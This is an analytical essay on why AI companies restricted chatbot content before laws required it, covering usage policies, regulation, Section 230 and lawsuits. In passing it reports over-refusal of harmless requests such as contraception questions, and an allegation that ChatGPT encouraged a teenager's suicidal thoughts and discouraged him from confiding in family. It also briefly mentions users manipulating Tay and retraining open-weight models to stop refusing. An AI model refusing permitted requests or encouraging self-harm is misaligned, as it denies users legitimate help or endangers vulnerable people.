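# Why AI firms restricted chatbot content before the law required it, and whether such restraint lasts

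## What did AI firms restrict, and did any law require it?

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images or sound in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of writing and pictures, and the systems can imitate nearly anything in those collections, including insults, pornography, propaganda and recipes for poison. From about 2019, the companies that build these systems began blocking many kinds of content, much of it lawful. In the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, an adult may write erotic fiction, draft a campaign leaflet or publish contempt for a religious group. By the end of 2021, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had banned its customers from generating any of these.

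A content restriction is any measure by which a firm stops its AI system from producing a kind of text, image or sound. It is voluntary if no statute or regulator required it when the firm adopted it. Voluntary restrictions are somewhat puzzling, because a firm that turns down a lawful request loses business and annoys a customer. Possible motives include fear of lawsuits or embarrassment, habits that staff brought from social media companies, demands from app stores and card networks, moral conviction, and a wish to keep regulators away. The motives also affect how long the restrictions will last, since a firm can drop a rule it adopted voluntarily. Whether a restriction was in fact voluntary depends on the country, the year and the kind of content.

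### How a restriction works

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot for an explicit love scene between two adult characters. The developer can intervene at five points.

The earliest point at which a developer can restrict content is the training data. It can remove a kind of material before training begins, so that the model trains on little of it and imitates it poorly. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model released in March 2023, in which the company described reducing the amount of "inappropriate erotic content" in the data before training.

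Developers next train the model on human feedback, which means that people compare or score its answers and the developer adjusts it to produce more of what they preferred. If they prefer a short apology to the love scene, the model learns to apologise. Models learn to refuse requests mainly through this training. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a list of risks that it wanted to train out of its Llama 2 model, ranging from terrorism and human trafficking to eating disorders and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Klyman points out that the list matches the prohibitions in the model's licence. A model that has learned to decline erotica may also decline a question about contraception. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, tested its Claude 3 models for such refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal.

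If the model would still write the scene, a classifier, which is a separate program that labels text as allowed or forbidden, may catch it. A company can run a classifier on the prompt, the answer or both. In 2021, OpenAI was already offering one free to developers who built on its models.

Firms back these technical measures with a contract, the usage policy (many call it an acceptable use policy), which lists what users may not do with the model. OpenAI (2021) barred content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", with an exception for sex education and wellness. A user may still get the model to produce such content, but doing so breaks the agreement, and the company may then, as a last step, suspend or close the account. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations before it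 acts, and the user may appeal.

These layers restrict different things. A usage policy binds the user, whereas a model behaviour policy sets out what the model should say or refuse. Klyman finds that model behaviour policies are generally broader, since many developers train their models to be polite but do not stop users from generating rudeness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, has one indicator for forbidden uses and another for forbidden model behaviours. The layers also vary by product. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI warned customers of its programming interface that they were using the "raw model", without a filter on biased or negative answers, and pointed them to a moderation tool they could add themselves.

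Most of these controls do not work on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The maker cannot inspect prompts or close accounts, and a downloader with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Even the licence may be hard to enforce in court, Klyman notes, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's files.

### The first rules, 2016 to 2022

At first, companies restricted content crudely, by withdrawing or withholding a whole system. Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline in March 2016 after users deliberately got it to post racist messages. OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model for nine months because it feared misuse.

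Detailed rules came with the first commercial product. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer access to its new GPT-3 models through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send prompts to a model that stays on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI said it chose this design partly because it could cut off anyone who misused the API, but could not recall a model once it had published the files. Every customer's application had to pass a review before launch, in which OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and what the customer would do about misuse. The company said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation, intentional deception and astroturfing (faking grassroots opinion). These rules dealt more with conduct than with content, and OpenAI did not mention sex or party politics in the announcement.

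The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records the next steps. In February 2021 the company made clear that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. On 15 November 2021 it added content guidelines, and three days later it abolished the waiting list, so any developer in a supported country could sign up. The guidelines prohibited nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it meant to allow some of the acceptable uses as its filters improved.

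Developers of open-weight models wrote their rules into licences instead. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in July 2022 under a licence that listed forbidden uses. The London company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under a similar licence in August. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) records restrictions in that licence on deceit, discrimination, exploitation, the misuse of personal data, and medical and legal uses.

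OpenAI was meanwhile relaxing its controls on developers. They no longer had to wait for approval of their applications from 25 October 2022, or register them from 9 November. OpenAI would instead look for violations afterwards, using automated and manual methods. That November, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after opening a public demonstration. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

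The order of OpenAI's steps suggests that it replaced customer vetting with content rules. In 2020 the company knew each customer and approved each product, so it could manage with few general rules about content. As it let in customers it didn't know, it needed rules that they could read and that software could help enforce. That would explain why a list of forbidden content appeared the same week the waiting list ended. It does not explain the choice of items, since a company could drop its waiting list and still let customers write campaign speeches.

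### What the usage policies banned

Klyman's study is the best record of the rules that developed in these years, although it describes them as of April 2024, some seventeen months after ChatGPT's launch. Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Nineteen were based in the United States. Twelve of the 30 released their main model with open weights. Some of the policies were separate documents, while others were part of a licence or the general terms of service.

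Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use that it prohibited, which gave 127 categories. In a second pass, Klyman checked each line of each policy against the list and marked a category for a policy only if the wording was nearly identical. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 prohibitions. Klyman then grouped closely related entries, and some of the resulting counts were as follows.

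| Content or use that the policy names | Policies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning or lobbying | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |
| Content that promotes eating disorders | 4 |

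The number of uses that firms prohibited varied widely. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere named 46 each, and Stability AI and Meta named 44 each. The search company Perplexity named 12, the American firm Together 7, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 6. Larger firms did not always prohibit more. All nine developers that banned political content were smaller companies or startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

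More of the policies name misinformation than child abuse material, and Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That inference is weaker than it looks, because all 30 policies also forbid illegal content, which covers child abuse material even where a policy does not name it, but not lawful falsehoods, which a firm has to name to ban. The totals also depend partly on drafting style. Prohibitions count as one category only if their wording is nearly identical, so a long, finely divided policy scores higher than a short, sweeping one, and Anthropic's total of 69 partly reflects how it words its policy. Open-weight developers averaged 24.5 prohibitions and closed developers 20, although open-weight developers have the least power to enforce them. Klyman suggests that this lack of power may be one reason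 they list more, since a firm takes on little burden by adding a rule it cannot enforce.

Some prohibitions protect developers' businesses rather than the public. Six developers forbade customers to train other models on their models' outputs, and sixteen more forbade customers to build a competing service. This use of the policies has lasted. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) includes a clarified ban on using its models or their outputs to train substitutes for them.

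Later surveys cover fewer firms in more depth. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, harm to children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had specific terms against sexually explicit material, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category for weapons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds a similar core of bans, on harm, lawbreaking and deceit, in the terms of Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. Each developer also added bans of its own, such as military use for DeepSeek and sexually explicit content for Google's Gemma.

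The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, looked at how eight firms worded their rules on hate speech and disinformation. Seven had rules on both subjects. xAI had neither when the think tank collected its terms in May and June 2025. (Davidson and colleagues found that xAI had a rule in this area, but their category combines hatred with incitement to violence, and they read a later version of the terms.) OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba banned misinformation or disinformation without defining it, and none of the seven explained what harm justified its entire ban. Courts in many democracies would have trouble upholding a statute that vague, but a private contract does not have to pass the same test.

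The think tank also sent 64 lawful but contentious prompts to each firm's model, and the results show that a firm's written policy is a poor guide to how its model behaves. Meta's policy banned both hate speech and disinformation, but its Llama 4 complied with 95 percent of the prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every abstract argument requested but only 58 percent of the Facebook posts.

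It is harder to see how firms enforce their rules than what the rules say. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six chatbots as of November 2025. All six firms restricted what users could enter and generate, made the user alone liable for the output, and reserved the right to suspend or terminate the service. None explained which violations would lead to which penalty. Klyman had found much the same a year and a half earlier, and noted that Google reported having taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

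### What the law required

Some content was illegal before chatbots existed, including child sexual abuse material, fraud, criminal threats, defamation and the sale of illegal drugs. More than 40 of Klyman's 127 categories relate to content that may be illegal. In these areas a firm's ban largely repeats the law, but the law forbids people to make or spread the material and did not generally require the maker of a text generator to build a filter. It was unclear how far the maker would be liable for what its model wrote, partly because nobody knew whether a chatbot would be covered by Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post.

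What counts as illegal content also varies by country. US law protects most hate speech, but several European states punish some of it, and France and Germany punish Holocaust denial. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of 16 company policies with eight government ones, found that Mistral, a French developer, explicitly banned denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust. That clause is close to French criminal law, but it would go beyond US law if an American firm adopted it.

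General laws could also apply to chatbots without mentioning them, most clearly in Italy. On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of any age check. On 30 March it issued a similar order against OpenAI over ChatGPT. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children from answers unsuited to their age. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and reopened the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

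Both orders rested on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018 and does not list what a chatbot may not say. They showed that a regulator could use a general statute to remove a chatbot from a national market within days, and could cite its answers to children in the complaint. That gave firms a reason to keep the restrictions they already had. The orders cannot explain why firms adopted those restrictions, because OpenAI's nine categories were more than a year old when the Garante first acted against a chatbot.

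The first rules telling AI firms what to block came from China. Its internet regulator issued provisions on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, in 2022. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed in July 2023 and took effect that August. *AIR 2024* counts 20 broad categories of risk in the Interim Measures. According to Klyman, they also require providers to act against people who use a service for illegal purposes, by warning them, limiting functions or ending the service. Regulation now required Chinese firms to do what American firms had chosen to put into their contracts. More detailed guidance in February 2024 listed 31 risks that developers must keep out of training data and output, from ethnic hatred and gender discrimination to the subversion of state power.

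China's rules have clearly affected both company policies and models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that the user policies of DeepSeek and of Baidu, the Chinese search company, cover more than 90 percent of the risk categories in the Interim Measures. Of the nine developers it compared, only these two prohibited disrupting social order. Klyman found that they forbade users to endanger national security, undermine national unity or damage the honour of the state, in wording taken directly from the official requirements. In the tests by The Future of Free Speech, only the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba refused to set out an abstract argument, and every such refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the Uyghurs or Taiwan.

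The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has required makers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on their models. Klyman stresses that the Act leaves these makers free to decide what the policies contain and does not oblige them to enforce them. The Act does prohibit or regulate certain practices, such as manipulation by subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. *AIR 2024* found only seven broad risk categories behind the Act's mandatory requirements, and 23 when it included the non-binding recitals and the older data protection law. It concluded that companies often ban more, and in more detail, than regulation requires. Its count was made before the Act applied, and it measures how many subjects the legal texts cover, not how strict they are. Still,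 the count and the text of the Act both suggest that European law did not dictate the content of usage policies.

The United States had even fewer legal requirements. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to report publicly the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their models, but did not promise to ban any particular use or to enforce their policies. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave instructions to federal agencies and left chatbot makers free to decide what their products would refuse. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

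Firms could release models without content rules. Klyman lists several models that had no usage policy, including Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1. The differences among existing policies are further evidence that no common legal duty produced them. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of several other large developers on fewer than 60 percent of the 127 categories, while Baidu and DeepSeek, which shared a regulator, agreed on more than 90 percent. Similarity alone is weak evidence of a shared legal duty, however. The policies of BigScience and two developers with closely related licences match one another just as well, probably because of copying.

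In the United States, then, AI firms did restrict chatbot content before the law required it, with the large exception of content that was already illegal. Their bans on adult content, most hate speech, political campaigning, lawful falsehood and much professional advice were voluntary until laws of 2025 and 2026 began to require particular safeguards. Many still are voluntary, such as the bans on political campaigning and academic dishonesty in OpenAI's policy of October 2025, since neither is generally a crime. In Europe less was voluntary from the start, because criminal law covered some hate speech and regulators could act through data protection law, but the firms still wrote their own lists. In China, restrictions on political content were compulsory for chatbots from August 2023 at the latest, and older rules for online services had been similar. Chinese law does not explain the American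 firms' restrictions. OpenAI had published its nine categories twenty months before China adopted the Interim Measures, and of the nine developers in *AIR 2024*, only DeepSeek and Baidu officially offered their services in mainland China.

Even when no law requires a company to ban certain content, it may do so because it fears a ruling that no court has yet made. Klyman interprets developers' bans on the 40-odd categories of potentially illegal content as an effort to reduce their liability.

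## How much did the fear of lawsuits matter?

Fear of liability is a plausible motive because a chatbot's maker lacks a legal protection that social media companies have relied on since 1996. Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a local dentist was convicted of fraud. The dentist can sue the user, but US law stops the dentist from suing Facebook as the publisher of the post. If a chatbot invents the same conviction when someone asks about the dentist, the dentist can sue only the company, because the person who asked the question accused nobody.

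The company would also find it harder to present itself as a bystander. It chose the training data, hired people to score the model's answers and decided which requests the model should refuse. A lawyer can trace a harmful answer back to those decisions. The harm may also fall on the user. A chatbot answers one person at a time, sometimes for months, and the conversation may reveal that this person is a child or is thinking of suicide. That makes it easier to argue that the company could have foreseen an injury.

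### How Section 230 came about

Before 1996, American judges decided cases about online services by analogy with print. A newspaper that prints a libel is liable for it much as the author is, but a bookseller is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a bookseller because the company had not reviewed the newsletter at issue before subscribers could read it.

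CompuServe's rival Prodigy marketed itself to families. It published content guidelines, ran software that screened messages for offensive words, and appointed forum leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its finance forum accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher, because it had chosen to control what appeared on its forums. The ruling made it legally safer for a service to delete nothing than to delete some offensive messages, because a service that did so could be liable for every libel it missed.

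Two members of Congress, Republican Chris Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 largely to reverse that ruling, and it became law in February 1996. Under its main clause, an online service does not count as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) lists federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking as the exceptions. Courts have read the protection broadly. AOL used it to defeat a suit over defamatory posts in 1997, and Facebook used it in a terrorism case in 2020.

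### Does it cover a model's own words?

The main clause of Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", and a company that built and trained the model that wrote a sentence seems to meet that definition. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Cox argued that a service loses its immunity if it helped to create the content. When someone challenges what ChatGPT has written as illegal, Cox concluded, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argues that developers are at least partial creators of their chatbots' output because they control the chatbots tightly and the output expresses their own editorial choices.

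There are also several arguments for immunity. Some courts have held that an algorithm is "content neutral" if it sorts or matches users' material without altering it, and that a company doesn't become the author by running one. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, writes that a chatbot maker could argue that its model processes whatever users type by the same neutral method, so the user is the source of the result. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Nolan that companies often keep immunity when their AI extracts snippets from other people's pages, as a search engine does. Miers thinks it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets round reasonable safeguards. Finally, one could treat the chatbot itself as the other "provider", though the law professor Eugene Volokh objected in 2023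 that immunity for a chatbot's libels would leave the victim with no one to sue.

Cox's reading is better for most of what a chatbot writes. Facebook ranks posts that already exist, but the model made up the conviction in the dentist's case. The arguments from quotation and manipulation are stronger, but they apply only to some outputs.

In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the application of Section 230 to AI products that evaluate, transform or summarise content as a question of first impression, meaning that no court had settled it. Courts have ruled mainly on related questions, and *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the firm's advice to clients, collects the decisions. A federal court in California held in 2024 that X kept its Section 230 immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, in 2024 and March 2026, the same court found that a company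 that uses generative AI to enhance or rewrite advertisements may contribute enough to lose that immunity, depending on the facts. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's personalised recommendations to a child, while a New York appeals court held in 2025 that it did protect Meta's recommendations.

AI firms have not been eager to settle whether Section 230 protects them. OpenAI could have invoked it in its first American defamation case and did not, and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, did not claim it in the first suit over a teenager's suicide. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who had worked on the case against Character.AI, told Nolan that the company's choice was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably invalid. Tran offers a different explanation, that a firm able to win on other grounds has no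 reason to risk a ruling that would deprive the whole industry of a possible defence.

Congress has not settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI either. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from its immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked the bill. A cautious lawyer therefore could not count on immunity in 2021, when OpenAI wrote its content guidelines, and still could not in late 2026.

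### Four ways to sue over what a chatbot writes

Without immunity, a firm can be sued under ordinary law. The oldest legal theory that plaintiffs have tried is defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. In May 2023 the editor of a website about guns asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host who had no part in the case, of embezzling the group's money. The editor soon discovered the error and never published the summary, but Walters sued OpenAI that June.

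A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant no reasonable person could have taken the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce false output showed it was neither negligent nor malicious, and that Walters had suffered no loss the law would compensate. OpenAI did not need to show that its model refused to discuss real people. A state trial court's decision binds no other judge, but this one suggests that a firm can protect itself against defamation claims with warnings and a record of technical effort.

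Suits over defective products have gone further. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. Garcia argued that the chatbot was a badly designed product with inadequate warnings. This approach avoids Section 230 by targeting the company's design choices instead of its role as a publisher, and it weakens the defence that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech.

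In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The judge found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care, because they could foresee the risks of a chatbot that imitates a person. The judge also faulted Character.AI for failing to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot.) Tran overstates the ruling in writing that the court resolved the matter "cleanly as a design defect". At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The judge also allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, and not the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed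 terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care, and plaintiffs usually plead it together with product defects. Matthew and Maria Raine pleaded both in August 2025, when they sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its own rules, which had once required its models to refuse to discuss self-harm and later required them to keep such conversations going. A plaintiff can use a voluntary restriction as evidence that the firm knew of a danger, and its later relaxation as evidence of fault.

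OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had not caused the death and that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards. A usage policy can therefore help a firm in court even if it never stopped the user, because the firm can call the conduct misuse. That doesn't settle whether the argument should succeed against a child's family, and Quinn Emanuel's review of April 2026 lists no ruling in the case.

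Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more similar suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Other suits try to extend negligence to new kinds of harm. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for coming off her medication. They accuse it of in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

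Under consumer protection law, by contrast, a state can bring the case itself and can base it on what the company told its customers. Garcia had included a claim of deceptive trade practices, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 for allegedly failing to protect minors. In a later court filing, a coalition of states objected that the company had marketed its app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks. This theory gives firms a reason to keep the safeguards they have advertised, but also a reason to advertise fewer of them.

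A change in federal law could narrow some of these claims. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold AI developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, but remain free to enforce child safety and consumer protection laws. Tran points out that the developer's responsibility is hard to separate from the user's when the developer's design and the user's prompts together produce the output. If Congress adopted the recommendation, firms would have less reason to fear lawsuits over fraud that users commit with their chatbots. Suits like Garcia's, which are based on the chatbot's design, could probably continue.

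### Character.AI from the first suit to bankruptcy

Character.AI is the clearest example of the effect of lawsuits on content restrictions. On the day that Garcia sued, in October 2024, the company announced changes to its models to make minors less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive content. It also announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the app, and a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide hotline. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers.

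More families sued in September 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. In October Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits had prompted many of those reports and some of the official interest, so they probably put pressure on the company beyond the legal risk itself. But the timing does not show that they caused the decision, because California had also passed a law that month requiring operators of companion chatbots to adopt suicide-prevention measures and extra safeguards for minors.

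Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), but its accounts suggest a more ordinary cause than lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures below, which 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court.

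| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Spending on computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total |
| Highest subscription revenue | $2.8 million a month |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million a month |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

Even in 2026, after it had cut costs, the company was spending about $7 million a month on computing, more than it had ever earned in a month, so it would have lost money even if nobody had sued. The company said legal costs contributed to its losses, and the suits may have done further damage by scaring off investors or pushing it to exclude young users. Larger AI firms also spend heavily, but they have been able to raise new money or draw on advertising revenue.

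Character.AI still faced the legal claims after it filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Disney offered $20 million. CBS News describes the offer as payment for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* describes it as a baseline bid for an auction. Character.AI, which had been worth $1 billion in 2023, said it would keep operating while it tried to sell the business.

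### What firms told their investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to their business, and shareholders can sue if they leave out an important one. Their lawyers therefore list almost everything that might go wrong. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters caution that disclosing a risk does not necessarily mean the company expects it to happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls these documents mostly repetitious boilerplate. A prospectus shows which dangers the lawyers thought specific enough to name, but not how much weight managers gave them when writing content rules.

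The most specific example comes from SpaceX, which took over xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that June, SpaceX said that the "Spicy" mode of Grok's image generator and the "Unhinged" mode of its voice assistant posed "heightened risks". It listed explicit content, misinformation, sexual images made without consent, and harassment among the possible results. It also disclosed class actions and investigations over allegations that people had used its products to make sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented.

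Lawsuits were only one of the risks SpaceX saw in these modes. In the same passage it warned of a backlash from users and advertisers, action by regulators, and limits on selling the products "through certain partners". It also said that it had already lost access to certain markets, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores. Any of these could give a company a reason to restrict content even if nobody could sue it.

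SpaceX also told investors that it relied on Section 230 and similar laws to protect "linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting". The list doesn't include generating text or images. This is only weak evidence that the company doubted it had immunity for Grok's output, because the list appears in a passage about intellectual property and mainly describes what a social network such as X does.

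The money a company sets aside for lawsuits is better evidence than its warnings. Under US accounting rules, a firm records a reserve when it considers a loss probable and can reasonably estimate the amount. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reported that SpaceX had reserved $530 million for litigation as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. By August 2026 the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX did not state how much of either sum related to Grok, and it had other disputes, including one over copyright in training data. The reserve may have fallen because SpaceX paid some claims or because it lowered its estimate.

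SpaceX can afford such sums more easily than a startup can. Even the larger reserve is only about an eighth of the $4.3 billion the company lost in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX has kept the modes it warned about, although PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* notes that the company added safeguards and put some features behind a paywall. In March 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Elon Musk said that Grok's image generator would allow whatever an R-rated film may show. A firm that expects to lose money in court may still decide that a permissive product is worth it.

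Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 has a different emphasis. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risks take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. Among misuses, Anthropic singled out malicious software, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and warned that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It added that a catastrophic incident might cost more than any insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. These fears give a firm a strong reason to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or pathogens, but no obvious reason to refuse an erotic story or a campaign speech.

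Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it warned that the resulting dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. This refusal restricted use rather than content, but it shows that restraint can also create legal and commercial risks.

All this evidence is from 2026, after years of litigation. It can't establish what worried OpenAI's staff in 2020 or 2021.

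### Do the dates and the bans fit?

Suits over what chatbots wrote to or about people did not cause the first restrictions, because hardly any had been filed. OpenAI published its nine forbidden categories in November 2021, a year and a half before Walters sued and almost three years before Garcia did. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the first wave of litigation against chatbot makers dealt largely with intellectual property, including the use of copyrighted works as training data.

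A company can fear a lawsuit before anyone files one, but AI firms gave other reasons for their restrictions before 2023. OpenAI justified its customer reviews in 2020 by the danger of harassment, spam and radicalisation, and its ban on adult content in 2021 by the weakness of its filters. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, issued joint advice on releasing language models. They recommended usage rules to prevent harm to people and society, and did not mention lawsuits as a reason. The omission is only weak evidence that fear of lawsuits was not the main motive, because lawyers discourage clients from announcing that a product may injure people. A plaintiff could later quote the statement to prove that the company had foreseen the harm.

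The choice of banned topics is stronger evidence. Liability can explain many of the bans that Klyman linked to potentially illegal content, but it explains the others less well. An American court would almost certainly reject a suit whose only complaint was that a company's chatbot had written a racist joke, a love scene between adults or a leaflet for a candidate. Such material is generally lawful and in most cases causes no injury that the law recognises. Yet OpenAI banned hateful, adult and political content in the same document as malware and deception.

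Firms also left some obvious lawsuit risks out of their policies. Most of the policies that Klyman studied did not name medical advice, although bad advice can kill and patients have long sued over it. Far more of them named misinformation, although false statements about public affairs rarely give anyone grounds to sue. Firms may have handled medical risk with disclaimers instead. A warning that the chatbot is not a doctor is less likely to drive customers away than a refusal, and the Walters ruling later suggested that warnings can work in court. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which a company can often show without banning a subject.

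American developers also wrote very different policies under much the same law. Amazon, Google and Meta had no rule on political content, while the far smaller OpenAI and Anthropic did, even though a richer company has more to lose in court.

Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation for the firms' contracts than for their chatbots' refusals. All six chatbot makers that Pandit and colleagues examined made the user solely liable for the output, and OpenAI cited its terms in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit. A long list of forbidden uses is easy to write and may help to shift blame, which would also explain why firms include prohibitions they rarely enforce. Fear of lawsuits would not explain why firms put effort into training models to decline lawful requests, since that makes the product worse for paying customers.

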